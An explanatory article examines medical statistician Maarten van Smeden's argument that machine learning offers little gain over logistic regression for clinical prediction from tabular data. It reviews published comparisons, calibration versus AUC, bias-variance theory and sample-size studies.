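# Maarten van Smeden on machine learning versus logistic regression in clinical prediction

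## What van Smeden claims, and the terms needed to follow it

Maarten van Smeden is a medical statistician and associate professor at UMC Utrecht, a university hospital in the Netherlands. He heads the methodology research programme of its Julius Center for Health Sciences and Primary Care. According to his UMC Utrecht staff profile, *Maarten van Smeden*, he works mainly on methods for developing, validating and implementing prediction models.

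In talks, social media threads and papers, van Smeden has argued that machine learning adds little over logistic regression, a much older statistical method, for predicting a patient's outcome from tabular data. Tabular data have one row per patient and one column per measured characteristic, such as age or blood pressure. His claim does not cover images, sound or free text.

### Clinical prediction models and logistic regression

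A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that uses facts about a patient to estimate the probability that they have or will develop a condition. Diagnostic models give the probability that the patient has the condition now, while prognostic models give the probability that it will appear within some period. *Variable selection for clinical prediction models in low-dimensional data*, a simulation study from July 2026, uses the prognostic model QRISK3 as its example. QRISK3 gives the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, such as a stroke or heart attack, based on age, sex, diabetes, cholesterol, systolic blood pressure and other risk factors. A doctor can use this risk to decide on preventive treatment or to reinforce lifestyle advice.

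Logistic regression is a common way to build such a model when the outcome is yes or no. It sets the log-odds of the outcome equal to a weighted sum of the predictors:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Here p is the patient's probability of the outcome, the x's are the predictors and the b's are their weights, or coefficients. The odds are p / (1 − p), so a risk of 20% means odds of 0.25, or one patient with the outcome for every four without it. The model uses the natural logarithm of the odds because a weighted sum can be any number, while a probability must stay between 0 and 1. If L is the value of the sum, then p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L)). Software finds the coefficients that make the outcomes in the development data as probable as possible.

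Take an invented model for the ten-year risk of a heart attack with two predictors, age in years and diabetes (1 for yes, 0 for no):

L = −7 + 0.07 × age + 0.8 × diabetes

For a 60-year-old with diabetes, L = −7 + 4.2 + 0.8 = −2. The odds are e^(−2), about 0.135, and the risk is 0.135 / 1.135, or about 12%. The same person without diabetes has L = −2.8 and a risk of about 6%. At age 80 the two risks are 35% and 20%. So diabetes multiplies the odds by about 2.2 (e^0.8) at every age, but adds 6 percentage points to the risk at 60 and nearly 16 at 80.

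An analyst can also make the formula more flexible by letting the log-odds follow a curve as age rises, or by adding a product of two predictors so that the effect of one depends on the other (an interaction). A fair comparison requires a well-specified regression, meaning one with sensibly chosen predictors, curves or interactions where needed, and enough data for its number of coefficients.

*Towards Trustworthy Patient-level Predictions* (Steyerberg, 2026), a keynote by a biostatistician who has written with van Smeden, gives an example of this, a logistic regression for the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Four of its six predictors (age, lesion size, the proportion of solid tissue, and the level of CA125, a protein in the blood) enter as flexible curves with two coefficients each. The other two are yes/no findings with one coefficient each, which makes ten coefficients in all.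 The calculated minimum for developing the model was 359 patients, and the data set had 1,133. A study that compares a neural network with a logistic regression that uses only straight lines and a handful of patients is comparing it with a much weaker model.

### AUC and calibration

Most comparisons of prediction methods report the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a model assigns a higher predicted risk to a random patient with the outcome than to a random patient without it, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. For example, of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 should have the outcome.

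A model can have good discrimination but poor calibration. For example, halving every risk predicted by a well-calibrated model would make the predictions too low without changing how they rank patients.

| Patients | Original predicted risk | Halved risk | Patients who had the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10% | 5% | 50 |
| 500 | 40% | 20% | 200 |

The original predictions are perfectly calibrated, since 50 is 10% of 500 and 200 is 40% of 500. The AUC compares each of the 250 patients who had the outcome with each of the 750 who did not, which gives 187,500 pairs. The patient with the outcome has the higher predicted risk in 90,000 pairs, the same risk in 82,500, and the lower risk in 15,000. Counting ties as half, the AUC is (90,000 + 41,250) / 187,500 = 0.70.

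Halving the risks changes none of these orderings, so the AUC stays at exactly 0.70. But the model now predicts 125 cases where 250 occurred. If a hospital treats everyone with a predicted risk above 25%, it would treat the whole second group using the original model. Using the halved one, it would treat nobody, including the 200 patients in that group who go on to have the outcome. A good AUC is therefore not enough to show that a model is good. *Separation-like irregularity and sample size optimism in high-discrimination logistic prediction models*, a paper from August 2026, cites earlier warnings about this, including that systematic over- or underestimation of risk is common even in models with high AUCs.

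Calibration itself comes in degrees, and Steyerberg separates four:

- Mean calibration: the average predicted risk matches the overall frequency of the outcome.
- Weak calibration: in addition, the predictions are neither too extreme nor too modest on the whole. Statisticians check this by fitting log-odds = a + bL in the test data, where L is now the log-odds that the model predicted. A slope b below 1 means the risks are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too modest.
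- Moderate calibration: observed frequencies follow predicted risks along the whole curve, from low to high.
- Strong calibration: the risk is right for every combination of patient characteristics, which Steyerberg calls a utopia.

In the halved example, the slope is about 1.15, fairly close to the ideal, although every predicted risk is half what it should be. An analyst who checked only the slope might accept the model.

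A calibration slope well below 1 is the usual sign of overfitting, where a model has fitted chance patterns in its development data and so predicts worse for new patients. The most convincing way to check for overfitting is external validation, which means testing the finished model on patients from another place or period.

### The claim and its limits

Van Smeden stated his position most concisely in slides for a September 2019 talk in Lausanne, and repeated it in Freiburg in March 2020. He uploaded both decks himself, so the wording is his own. He called machine learning versus statistics a "false dichotomy". He granted that advanced methods show promise on data such as images, but wrote that on tabular data, comparisons of the methods "show little added value in medical applications".

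That last statement is limited to medicine, so better results from machine learning in predicting loan defaults would not count against it. "Little" allows for some gain, and for particular data sets where the gain is real. The statement also summarizes published comparisons, chiefly those collected by Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019) in *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning over logistic regression* (van Smeden is not an author). If those comparisons were unfair or too small, the statement loses its support, whether or not it is true. Van Smeden separately explains why the methods should often perform about equally well, starting from the different sources of prediction error.

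Van Smeden reconciles calling the dichotomy false with reporting who wins by treating "machine learning" as the name of a culture, a community with its own habits and vocabulary, rather than a fixed set of methods. Logistic regression shows why it is difficult to divide the fields by method, since textbooks in both teach it. A computer scientist may list it among the basic machine learning algorithms, while a statistician calls it statistics.

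For the purpose of comparison he therefore adopts a working definition: machine learning means methods outside traditional regression. The main ones are these.

- Decision trees split patients into ever smaller groups by yes/no questions, such as whether age is above 65.
- Random forests average the predictions of many trees, each grown on a random part of the data.
- Boosting adds small models, usually trees, one after another, so that each corrects some of the error that the earlier ones left.
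- Support vector machines look for the boundary that separates patients with and without the outcome by the widest margin.
- Neural networks pass the predictors through layers of simple computing units, and deep learning uses many such layers.

Most of these methods can find curves and interactions in the data without an analyst writing them into a formula beforehand. This ability makes them promising on tabular data, but it is also why they can overfit.

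The definition still leaves some methods hard to classify. The lasso, for instance, is a regression with a penalty that shrinks coefficients and sets some of them to zero, and both statisticians and machine learning researchers claim it. How a reviewer classifies the lasso can slightly change the result of a comparison. But the definition is good enough for this question, because few people would hesitate to call a random forest or a deep neural network machine learning.

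Other researchers attach conditions that van Smeden's slide left out. *Separation-like irregularity and sample size optimism in high-discrimination logistic prediction models* states that logistic regression can compete with more complex algorithms on tabular predictors when samples are finite and the signal is modest relative to the noise. Every sample is finite, so the comparison depends largely on how large a sample must be before more complex algorithms do better.

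### How the position developed

In 2018 van Smeden warned against dismissing new algorithms out of hand, and blamed modelers more than models for what goes wrong. That view fits the later "false dichotomy" claim. Having too few patients, or not testing the model in a second hospital, is as much a problem for a regression as for a random forest, and switching methods fixes neither problem.

By 2021 he was declaring his scepticism about AI hype as an intellectual interest, much as medical researchers declare payments from drug companies. This is a reason to check his statements against studies by people who do not share his scepticism, though it does not mean his reading of the evidence is wrong.

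His 2023 slides still include the 2019 review, but their text no longer contains the sentence about little added value, and he lists real advances in AI. This is probably a change of emphasis rather than a retraction, made when AI had clearly become good at tasks unrelated to tables of patient data. He may well have still made the point aloud, since slides are only prompts for a speaker.

In June 2025 he posted that a slightly higher AUC makes a model better but does not make it good. An increase from 0.70 to 0.72 means that the model ranks two more pairs of patients in every hundred correctly. The improved model may still predict risks half as high as they should be, or may be untested on patients from outside the hospital that built it. So even when machine learning outperforms logistic regression, the benefit can be small.

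If a small lead in AUC is little reason to prefer a random forest, then by the same reasoning a tie in AUC is little reason to prefer logistic regression, which could be just as badly calibrated. If the post is right, it weakens any verdict based on AUC alone, and much of the published evidence on both sides relies only on AUC.

His most recent papers focus less on the choice of algorithm. In *The Enemies of Reliable and Useful Clinical Prediction Models*, Van Calster, van Smeden and colleagues (2026) describe the current state of applied prediction modelling as poor. They review twelve challenges, which they call enemies, under four headings: context, data, design and analysis, and scientific culture. They write that many models are developed with suboptimal methods and never evaluated, and so have little effect on care. They call for "fewer but better models", with more resources for validation,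 implementation, and studies of whether a model improves care.

The review's abstract contains no verdict for or against machine learning, but the body does discuss the subject. Discoveries in Health Policy's *Van Calster (2025) Why Adoption of Clinical Predictors Is So Low* (2025) points to a passage in the review on AI and machine learning in the Banff classification, the international scheme for diagnosing rejection in transplanted organs. That blog post is dated 5 September 2025, six months before the journal volume, so the review dates from the same period as the June post about AUC.

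In June 2026, Carriero, de Hond and colleagues, with van Smeden as last author, published *Preliminary appraisal of machine learning–based prediction models*. They name three persistent barriers to using prediction models in routine care: insufficient reporting, limited generalizability beyond the population used to develop the model, and a lack of accessible, user-friendly software. They write that these problems are "especially pronounced" for models labeled machine learning or artificial intelligence. They propose five questions for a first appraisal of such models in papers submitted to or published in medical journals.

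This criticism differs from the one in Lausanne. A boosted tree model could predict somewhat better than regression and still fail on all three counts because its developers published no usable software or tested it in only one hospital. Better reporting and more testing would answer the 2026 criticism but would not affect the 2019 claim.

Van Smeden's colleagues still draw the 2019 boundary between kinds of data. In his May 2026 keynote, Steyerberg concluded that machine learning and regression perform similarly at group level on simple prediction tasks, and he treated image and text analysis separately. His agreement adds no independent support, because he co-wrote both the 2019 review and the "enemies" review and cited the 2019 review as his evidence. Van Smeden works with both kinds of data. The 2026 publications on his UMC Utrecht profile include a study of methods for explaining deep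 neural networks that classify electrocardiograms, which are recorded signals rather than tables of patient characteristics.

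## Published comparisons of machine learning and regression

Van Smeden's main evidence is the 2019 review by Christodoulou and colleagues. They searched the medical database MEDLINE on 8 August 2017 for articles published since the start of 2016. An article qualified if it developed a model for individual patients from two or more predictors and compared logistic regression with machine learning. They excluded models for single images or signals, and papers that introduced a new method, whose authors have an obvious interest in the result.

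Of 927 articles, 71 qualified, and their most common subjects were cancer and cardiovascular disease. Sample sizes ranged from 72 to almost 4 million patients, with a median of 1,250. The studies considered a median of 19 candidate predictors and had a median of eight events per predictor, where events are the patients with the outcome, or those without it if they were fewer.

Single classification trees appeared in 30 studies, random forests in 28, neural networks in 26 and support vector machines in 24. Only three of the studies with neural networks clearly used more than one hidden layer, so the review provides almost no evidence about deep learning. The category of "other" algorithms included boosting.

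The reviewers asked five questions about each comparison:

- Was the validation biased, or unclear?
- Did the data guide the selection of variables beforehand for one method but not the other?
- Did the researchers prepare continuous variables, such as age, differently for the two methods?
- Did the two methods start from different predictors?
- Did the researchers correct for a rare outcome in only one of them?

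A comparison had a low risk of bias only if the answer to all five questions was no. A single "unclear" made the risk high.

The studies yielded 282 comparisons of AUC. The reviewers averaged the differences on the logit scale, ln(AUC / (1 − AUC)), because the AUC cannot exceed 1 and a gain of 0.02 is harder to achieve at 0.95 than at 0.70. The last column below shows what their results would mean if regression had an AUC of 0.75.

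| Comparisons | Number | Machine learning minus regression, logit AUC (95% interval) | Equivalent AUC for machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk of bias | 145 | 0.00 (−0.18 to 0.18) | 0.75 (0.71 to 0.78) |
| High risk of bias | 137 | 0.34 (0.20 to 0.47) | 0.81 (0.79 to 0.83) |
| All | 282 | 0.25 (0.12 to 0.38) | 0.79 (0.77 to 0.81) |

Machine learning's average advantage came entirely from comparisons with a known or possible flaw. The most common problem was validation, which was unclear or potentially biased in 48 of the 71 studies. Typically, researchers had selected variables or tuned an algorithm on all the data, including the patients meant for testing, or had not made clear whether they had. Seven studies did no validation.

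Such mistakes hide overfitting, so they inflate the apparent performance of a flexible method more than that of a regression. *Comparative Performance of 3 Analytical Models in Identifying Associated Factors*, a more recent study of Chinese adults with both poor lung function and depression, shows how large this effect can be. The AUC of the boosting program XGBoost fell from 0.844 in the training data to 0.658 in the test data, while that of logistic regression fell from 0.753 to 0.665.

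The review contrasts different studies, and those at high risk of bias may also have differed in other ways, such as disease or sample size. The interval for the low-risk group includes an average gain or loss of about 0.03 in AUC. The reviewers' conclusion that they found "no evidence of superior performance" is therefore better supported than their title, which says the review shows "no performance benefit".

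### Objections to the review

One objection is that papers draw the line between regression and machine learning in different places. Christodoulou and colleagues counted penalized regressions, such as the lasso, as regression. Weng, Reps and colleagues (2017), in *Can machine-learning improve cardiovascular risk prediction using routine clinical data?*, listed plain logistic regression among their four machine learning algorithms. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, called logistic regression statistical if the analyst fixes the predictors and settings in advance, and "machine learning–based" if cross-validation tunes the penalty and an algorithm may pick the predictors.

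The choice probably matters little here, since only 15 of the 71 studies used penalized regression, and nine of those also used ordinary regression. Even if the lasso outperformed ordinary regression, that would not be a reason to prefer a random forest.

Poor tuning is a more serious complaint. Most machine learning methods have settings that control their flexibility, such as the depth of a tree. For the most common algorithms, researchers in at least half of the studies did not clearly explain how they chose these settings, so some of the methods may have performed below their potential. But the regressions were often poorly built too. Only seven studies examined whether predictors had curved effects, 63 did not mention interactions, and 20 cut at least some continuous predictors into categories, which discards information. None of the five questions about risk of bias covers tuning, curved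 effects or interactions, so a study could be rated at low risk as long as researchers treated both methods alike, even if they applied both poorly.

The 0.00 average also includes single trees, which were the most common machine learning method in the review and consistently performed worst. The other algorithms performed similarly. Someone choosing between logistic regression and a random forest would want the average recalculated without single trees.

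The review contains almost no evidence on calibration, because 56 of the 71 studies did not address it. Only one study used decision curve analysis, which weighs the benefit of treating patients who need it against the harm of treating those who do not. Hu and colleagues make this a central criticism, and add that the review did not explore why the methods differed where they did. Christodoulou and colleagues had already acknowledged that last limitation and recommended testing different scenarios on the same data sets.

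Van Smeden co-authored a later review that documented the same gap. *Systematic review identifies the design and methodological conduct of studies* (Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues, 2023) examined 152 studies of machine learning prediction models from 2018 and 2019. The studies gave no calibration measures for 494 of 522 models, and 125 of the studies reported no sample size calculation. The review did not compare these models with regression, so it cannot show which performs better. Sample size is a problem for regression too. Hu and colleagues cite a 2023 review in which 73% of logistic regression models had fewer patients than the recommended minimum.

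The last objection is that the review's search ended in 2017, so it missed most of the work with modern boosting and found few studies with very many predictors, where some researchers expect machine learning to do best. The review's 23 comparisons with more than 100 predictors were all at high risk of bias, and their median difference in AUC was only −0.005.

### The coronary mortality study

Van Smeden uses one study with hundreds of predictors as a warning. In *Machine learning models in electronic health records can outperform conventional survival models* (2018), Steele, Denaxas and colleagues predicted death from any cause in 82,197 English patients with coronary artery disease, 18,930 of whom died during follow-up. They built their models on two thirds of the patients and tested them on the rest.

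Their conventional model was a Cox regression, which models the time until an event. It multiplies a baseline death rate by a factor that depends on a weighted sum of the predictors. Experts had chosen its 27 predictors, and continuous ones such as age entered the model as linear terms. The competing models could use 586 variables from the patients' records, including diagnoses, prescriptions and laboratory tests. The C-index, the equivalent of the AUC for time-to-event data, is the chance that a model correctly predicts which of two patients will die first.

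| Model | Predictors | C-index |
|---|---|---|
| Age alone | 1 | 0.74 |
| Cox regression | 27, chosen by experts | 0.793 |
| Random forest | 98, selected from the larger set | 0.797 |
| Elastic net | 270 kept out of 586 | 0.801 |

The elastic net outperformed the Cox regression by 0.008, or eight more correctly ordered pairs in every thousand. With so many patients, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could come from the different method, the 559 additional variables available to the better-performing models, or both. The headline comparison alone does not show how much each contributed.

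Other results in the paper suggest that the variables explain the difference in performance. When Steele and colleagues gave a random forest the same 27 predictors, its C-index was similar to that of the best Cox models, but its calibration was worse by about 0.1 on a scale where 0.5 is very poor and 1 is perfect. Imputing missing values nearly closed the calibration gap, though they suspected that this had leaked information from the test patients. They also gave Cox regression access to the larger set of variables. Using 155 variables, with the continuous ones divided into tenths, it matched the other models on the C-index and had the best median calibration.

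The elastic net is a form of regression that combines the lasso's penalty with a ridge penalty, which never removes a predictor entirely. The authors applied it to a Cox model, so it still multiplied a baseline death rate by a factor based on a weighted sum. Regression therefore ranked first under the 2019 review's classification, 0.004 ahead of the random forest.

The study does support the claim that an algorithm can predict as well without an expert choosing the variables, which saves researchers a lot of time. But the useful variables included home visits by doctors, and Steele and colleagues warn that the predictive value of such a variable will change with local rules for visits and the way practices record them.

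### Comparisons with the same predictors

Lynam, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Logistic regression has similar performance to optimised machine learning algorithms*, gave every method the same seven predictors to tell type 1 from type 2 diabetes in adults diagnosed by the age of 50. They tuned six machine learning algorithms but limited logistic regression to straight-line effects. They developed the models on 960 patients from Exeter, 135 of whom had type 1, and tested them on 504 from the Oxford area.

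| Method | AUC in Oxford (95% interval) | Calibration slope (ideal 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.95 (0.92 to 0.97) | 0.90 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 0.94 (0.92 to 0.97) | 1.00 |
| Support vector machine | 0.94 (0.92 to 0.97) | 0.91 |
| Adaptive splines (regression with automatic bends) | 0.94 (0.92 to 0.97) | 0.80 |
| Random forest | 0.94 (0.91 to 0.96) | 1.41 |
| Boosting | 0.93 (0.90 to 0.96) | 0.98 |
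| Nearest neighbours (outcomes of the most similar patients) | 0.92 (0.89 to 0.95) | 1.50 |

Logistic regression had the highest AUC, but the intervals overlap so much that the order means little. The neural network and boosting were best calibrated. Logistic regression overestimated the chance of type 1 diabetes in patients with predicted risks above 85%. That error would rarely change treatment. Doctors would start insulin at much lower probabilities because untreated type 1 diabetes can kill, while unnecessary insulin is mainly inconvenient and expensive.

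The comparison is fair, but the prediction problem is easy. One of the seven predictors was a test for antibodies typical of type 1 diabetes, and a linear model already had an AUC of 0.95, which left little room for a flexible method to do better.

A much larger comparison also found similar AUCs across methods. In *Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models*, Li, Sperrin and colleagues (2020) applied 19 prediction methods to the records of 3.6 million patients at 391 English general practices to predict the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. The methods included random forests, neural networks, boosting, logistic regression and Cox models, and all but one of the models used the predictors of QRISK3. All the models had a C-statistic, a ranking measure like the AUC, of about 0.87. Small samples cannot explain this similarity, but the flexible methods may have had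 little room to improve on regression because experts had already chosen the 22 predictors.

Yet the models' predictions for individual patients differed. For patients with a QRISK3 risk of about 10%, the predicted risk ranged from 2.9% to 9.2% in one random forest and from 2.4% to 7.2% in one neural network. Of the 223,815 patients with a QRISK3 risk above 7.5%, a possible threshold for treatment, 57.8% would fall below it under another model.

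Part of this disagreement comes from censoring, which means losing track of a patient before the ten years are over, for instance because they move away. When Li and colleagues removed everyone lost in this way, only about 450,000 patients remained. Many of the models were yes/no methods used where survival methods were needed. They counted a patient who left after two healthy years as healthy for all ten, and so predicted risks that were too low. This was also true of logistic regression, one version of which predicted risks of 2.2% to 5.8% for patients with a QRISK3 risk of about 10%.

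Censoring does not fully explain the differences between models. When the researchers left out the censored patients, the predicted risks changed but still varied as much between models. Even the same algorithm gave the same person different risks in different software packages. Models with the same AUC can therefore give a patient different risks, and choosing one for convenience can affect who gets a statin.

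### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Summaries of the recent literature often rank boosting above other methods. *The Ceiling Is in the Channel* (2026) draws on 30 reviews and primary studies, and gives typical AUCs of 0.78 to 0.80 for logistic regression, 0.81 to 0.84 for random forests and 0.83 to 0.87 for boosting. But these figures come from different diseases, sample sizes and predictors, and the paper notes that they cannot isolate the effect of the method.

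Two narrower reviews show how unstable such figures are. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk prediction models for anastomotic leak*, which covers a complication of stomach cancer surgery, reported a pooled external AUC of 0.846 for machine learning, from two studies, and 0.775 for regression, from four. The difference could be due to chance (P = 0.09). *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy*, which covers stroke, reported a higher mean AUC for regression (0.83) than for machine learning (0.81). The AUCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.98 for machine learning models and from 0.78 to 0.87 for regression models.

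Studies that run both machine learning and regression on the same patients are better evidence. XGBoost clearly outperformed regression in *Multicenter machine learning prediction of postoperative heart failure in elderly patients* and in *Explainable Machine Learning for Concurrent Screening of Elevated Work-Related Fatigue*, which used routine data on factory workers. The methods performed similarly in *Development and internal-external validation of a risk prediction model for acute pain*, which studied patients treated for liver cancer. Regression performed slightly better in *Development and external validation of a prediction model for 90-day readmission*, which studied older patients with chronic lung disease and heart complications.

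| Outcome | Test | XGBoost AUC | Logistic regression AUC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Cross-validation | 0.77 | 0.68 | +0.09 |
| Heart failure after surgery | External | 0.92 | 0.862 | +0.06 |
| Pain after treatment | External | 0.707 | 0.684 | +0.02 |
| Readmission within 90 days | External | 0.808 | 0.825 | −0.02 |

A lead of 0.06 or 0.09 is substantial. The heart failure result is more impressive because it comes from external validation, though the interval for regression (0.806 to 0.918) is wide and ends just below the XGBoost figure. In the fatigue study, a paired test makes chance an unlikely explanation (P < 0.01), but nobody had yet tested the model on workers from elsewhere.

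The readmission study is a reason to wait for external validation. In the development data, XGBoost led with an AUC of 0.964 to 0.895. The researchers estimated how far overfitting had inflated each AUC by bootstrapping, which refits a model on many random resamples of the patients. XGBoost still led after this correction, by 0.913 to 0.841, but it no longer led in the external cohort. Overfitting that the correction missed could explain this, as could real differences between the two groups of patients.

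Larger data sets do not automatically favour boosting either. *Real-world risk stratification for coronary heart disease* uses records shared between healthcare providers to predict the disease one year ahead. XGBoost had a prospective AUC of 0.871, and the narrow interval (0.869 to 0.873) suggests a very large cohort. The researchers called the lasso's performance comparable, and preferred XGBoost partly because it handles missing values and finds interactions automatically. An ensemble method reached 0.888, but its AUC had been 0.952 in the retrospective data, a fall nearly four times as large as its lead over XGBoost. A few studies cannot rule out that boosting clearly outperforms regression on some large data sets, especially those with many predictors and complicated interactions. Boosting is also no longer regression's only rival, as a pretrained model ranked first on the clinical tasks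 in *TabBioMed* (2026), a benchmark of biomedical tables.

The choice of predictors can matter more than the choice of method. In *An interpretable XGBoost model for contrast-associated acute kidney injury*, boosting with eight predictors did much better than a basic clinical model but only slightly better than logistic regression with the same eight. The researchers concluded that much of the predictive information came from the predictors.

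Hu and colleagues go further and argue that no method is best everywhere, and that better data would improve clinical models more than greater complexity would. The kidney and coronary studies only partly fit that view, because they show the value of adding predictors rather than measuring existing ones more accurately. To test the proposal directly, researchers would have to improve a data set's quality and compare the gain with that from switching methods.

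## Theory and simulations on why the methods often tie

Van Smeden's slides explain the ties with a standard result about prediction error. The expected squared error of a prediction is a sum of three parts:

expected squared error = irreducible error + bias² + variance

The error is the difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, coded as 1 if it occurs and 0 if it does not. Irreducible error remains even if the true relation between the measured predictors and the outcome is known. The other two parts, bias and variance, describe how predictions would behave if researchers repeated a study many times, each time building the model on a new sample of the same size. Bias is the gap between the average prediction for a patient and that patient's true risk. Variance measures how widely the predictions scatter around their average. Only bias and variance depend on the model.

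If a patient's true risk, given the measured predictors, is 20%, a perfect model predicts 0.20. Its squared error is 0.8² = 0.64 if the outcome occurs and 0.2² = 0.04 if it doesn't, so its expected squared error is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. For a model that predicts 0.25, the expected squared error is 0.2 × 0.5625 + 0.8 × 0.0625 = 0.1625. Replacing that model with the perfect one reduces the expected squared error by only about 1.5%.

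Higher variance can also offset lower bias. Suppose a regression that misses an interaction gives this patient 23% on average, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points between samples. A random forest gives 20% on average, but with a standard deviation of 5 points.

| | Bias² | Variance | Total error, with 0.16 irreducible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.0009 | 0.0016 | 0.1625 |
| Random forest | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.1625 |
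| Regression, four times the patients | 0.0009 | 0.0004 | 0.1613 |
| Random forest, four times the patients | 0 | 0.0006 | 0.1606 |

The last two rows are for four times as many patients, assuming that this halves each standard deviation. More data reduce variance but do not remove the regression's bias, so the forest now has the lower total error, though by less than half a percent.

### Limits of the argument

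Van Smeden points out that irreducible error is irreducible only for a given set of predictors, so new predictors or types of data can reduce it. If a new blood test showed that half of the patients with a 20% risk really had a risk of 5% and the other half 35%, the expected squared error of a perfect model would fall from 0.16 to 0.1375. That is nine times the gain from correcting a predicted risk of 25% to 20%. If the new information is a scan that only a neural network can use well, the choice of method matters a great deal, but van Smeden's claim is about tabular data and doesn't cover that case.

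A small change in average error can also alter decisions. If doctors treat patients whose risk is above 22%, they will treat every patient like the one in the example if they use the model that predicts 25%, and none if they use the perfect model. So the decomposition explains why overall performance measures barely differ, but the models are not interchangeable, as Li and colleagues' comparison also showed.

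### Hand's "illusion of progress"

Van Smeden also cites the statistician David Hand, who argued in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006) that simple methods make most of the achievable gains and leave little for sophisticated ones. Hand illustrated diminishing returns with correlated predictors. If each has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome and with every other predictor, the first explains 25% of the variation in the outcome, the second adds about 8 percentage points and the third about 4.

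That example is about adding predictors, so Hand also compared methods directly. For each of ten randomly selected data sets, he compared the lowest published error rate with the error rate of linear discriminant analysis, a very old method that separates groups with a weighted sum. As a baseline, he put every case in the most common group. Three of the ten data sets were medical.

| Data set | Baseline error | Linear method | Best published method | Share of the possible gain from the linear method |
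|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes (Pima) | 35.0% | 22.1% | 19.8% | 85% |
| Heart disease (Cleveland) | 56.0% | 14.1% | 14.1% | 100% |
| Breast cancer (Wisconsin) | 34.5% | 3.8% | 2.6% | 96% |

In all ten, the linear method achieved at least 85% of the possible gain. Hand added that small advantages may disappear in practice because future cases often differ from the development data, and because researchers get the best results from the methods they know best.

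A linear method can achieve a large share of the possible gain and still have a much higher error rate than the best method, as Willi Sauerbrei pointed out to Hand. On one data set, the linear method's error rate was 8.3%, nearly six times the best method's 1.4%. Hand replied that such a gap affects only a small proportion of new cases. Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, objected that overhyped methods can still be important progress. In his rejoinder, Hand agreed that there had been substantial advances and questioned only their size in practical problems. He also accepted that the ratio of error rates might be the right measure for a zip code classifier, where the data change little over time.

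Stine, in *Comment*, had expected Hand to give more real examples of complex models failing. The criticism is fair because the ten comparisons show that gains are small, but not that they disappear in use. The readmission study described earlier, in which XGBoost's advantage disappeared in new patients, is closer to what Stine wanted.

### Why flexible methods need more data

A logistic regression with ten predictors and only linear terms estimates ten coefficients and an intercept, using data from every patient for each. Building a decision tree involves selecting which variable to split on and where, then doing the same within each branch. After three rounds of even splits, 1,000 patients with 100 events become eight groups of 125 with about 12 events each. The next split in each group depends on those few events, so a different sample could easily produce a different tree. Random forests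 and boosting reduce this variance by combining many trees, but they still have to estimate from the data the form of the relationships that an analyst using regression assumes in advance.

Van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg (2014), in *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry*, measured how much data each method needs. They took three groups of patients (1,282 with head and neck cancer, 1,731 with traumatic brain injury and 3,181 with minor head injury) and copied them 6 to 20 times to make large artificial cohorts. They fitted five methods to each cohort, then simulated new outcomes from each fitted model in turn, treating that model as the truth. Finally, they developed models on increasingly large samples from one half of the cohort and tested them on the other half.

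They measured optimism, which is the AUC in the development sample minus the AUC in the test half. The table gives the number of events per variable at which optimism fell below 0.01.

| Cohort | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Head and neck cancer | 55 to 127 | 850, only when a forest generated the outcomes |
| Traumatic brain injury | 18 to 23 | 163, only when a forest generated the outcomes |
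| Minor head injury | 14 to 28 | never |

Support vector machines and neural networks also needed far more data than regression and never reached the target for minor head injury. Single trees needed as few as 11 to 17 events per variable for minor head injury, but predicted poorly. The regression figures for minor head injury exclude simulations in which a tree or a forest generated the outcomes, because no method reached the target in those.

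A random forest can fit its development data almost perfectly, so its optimism can stay high even when it predicts well for new patients. Van der Ploeg and colleagues found that forests and logistic regression had similar AUCs in the test data. High optimism is a reason to ignore a forest's AUC in its development data, but it doesn't mean the forest predicts poorly. The study used default settings and cohorts with few curved effects, which limited what flexible methods could gain.

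In *Sample Size Requirements for Popular Classification Algorithms in Tabular Clinical Data*, Silvey and Liu (2024) used a measure based on performance in new patients. Using 16 data sets with 70,000 to 1 million records, they estimated how large a sample each method needed to come within 0.02 of its AUC on the full data.

| Method | Median sample size | Average events per variable |
|---|---|---|
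| Logistic regression | 696 | 11 |
| Random forest | 3,404 | 231 |
| XGBoost | 9,960 | 205 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 12,298 | 342 |

Each method was measured against its own final AUC, so the sample sizes don't show when one method overtakes another. On the cholesterol data, regression needed 1,368 patients to come close to its final AUC of 0.669. XGBoost needed 65,556 to come close to 0.736, but it may have passed regression long before that. Silvey and Liu also used default settings, and noted that tuned forests and boosting can outperform regression with fewer than 5,000 patients.

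With all the data, XGBoost had the best or joint best AUC on 14 of the 16 data sets and beat logistic regression by 0.028 on average. This is evidence against a general tie, but it is weaker than it looks. Eight of the data sets, apparently the seven with exactly a million records and one on breast tumours, were artificial, generated from smaller real ones. XGBoost's average lead was 0.044 on those eight and only 0.012 on the rest. The regressions apparently had no nonlinear terms or interactions, so a well-specified regression might have closed part of the gap.

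The studies in the 2019 review had a median of eight events per variable, which is low even for regression, so their results are weak evidence of what flexible methods can do with enough data. Hu and colleagues list other features of clinical tables that tend to favour regression: noisy measurements, few predictors, and mostly straight-line effects with few interactions.

### Letting each method generate the truth

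In a simulation, researchers choose how to generate the outcomes, and that choice can favour one method, which van der Ploeg and colleagues called a "home advantage". In their brain injury cohort, logistic regression scored 0.806 and the random forest 0.744 when regression generated the outcomes. When a forest generated them, the forest scored 0.988 and regression 0.817. The forest's lead is probably exaggerated, because the forest was trained on ten copies of every patient and could nearly memorize who died.

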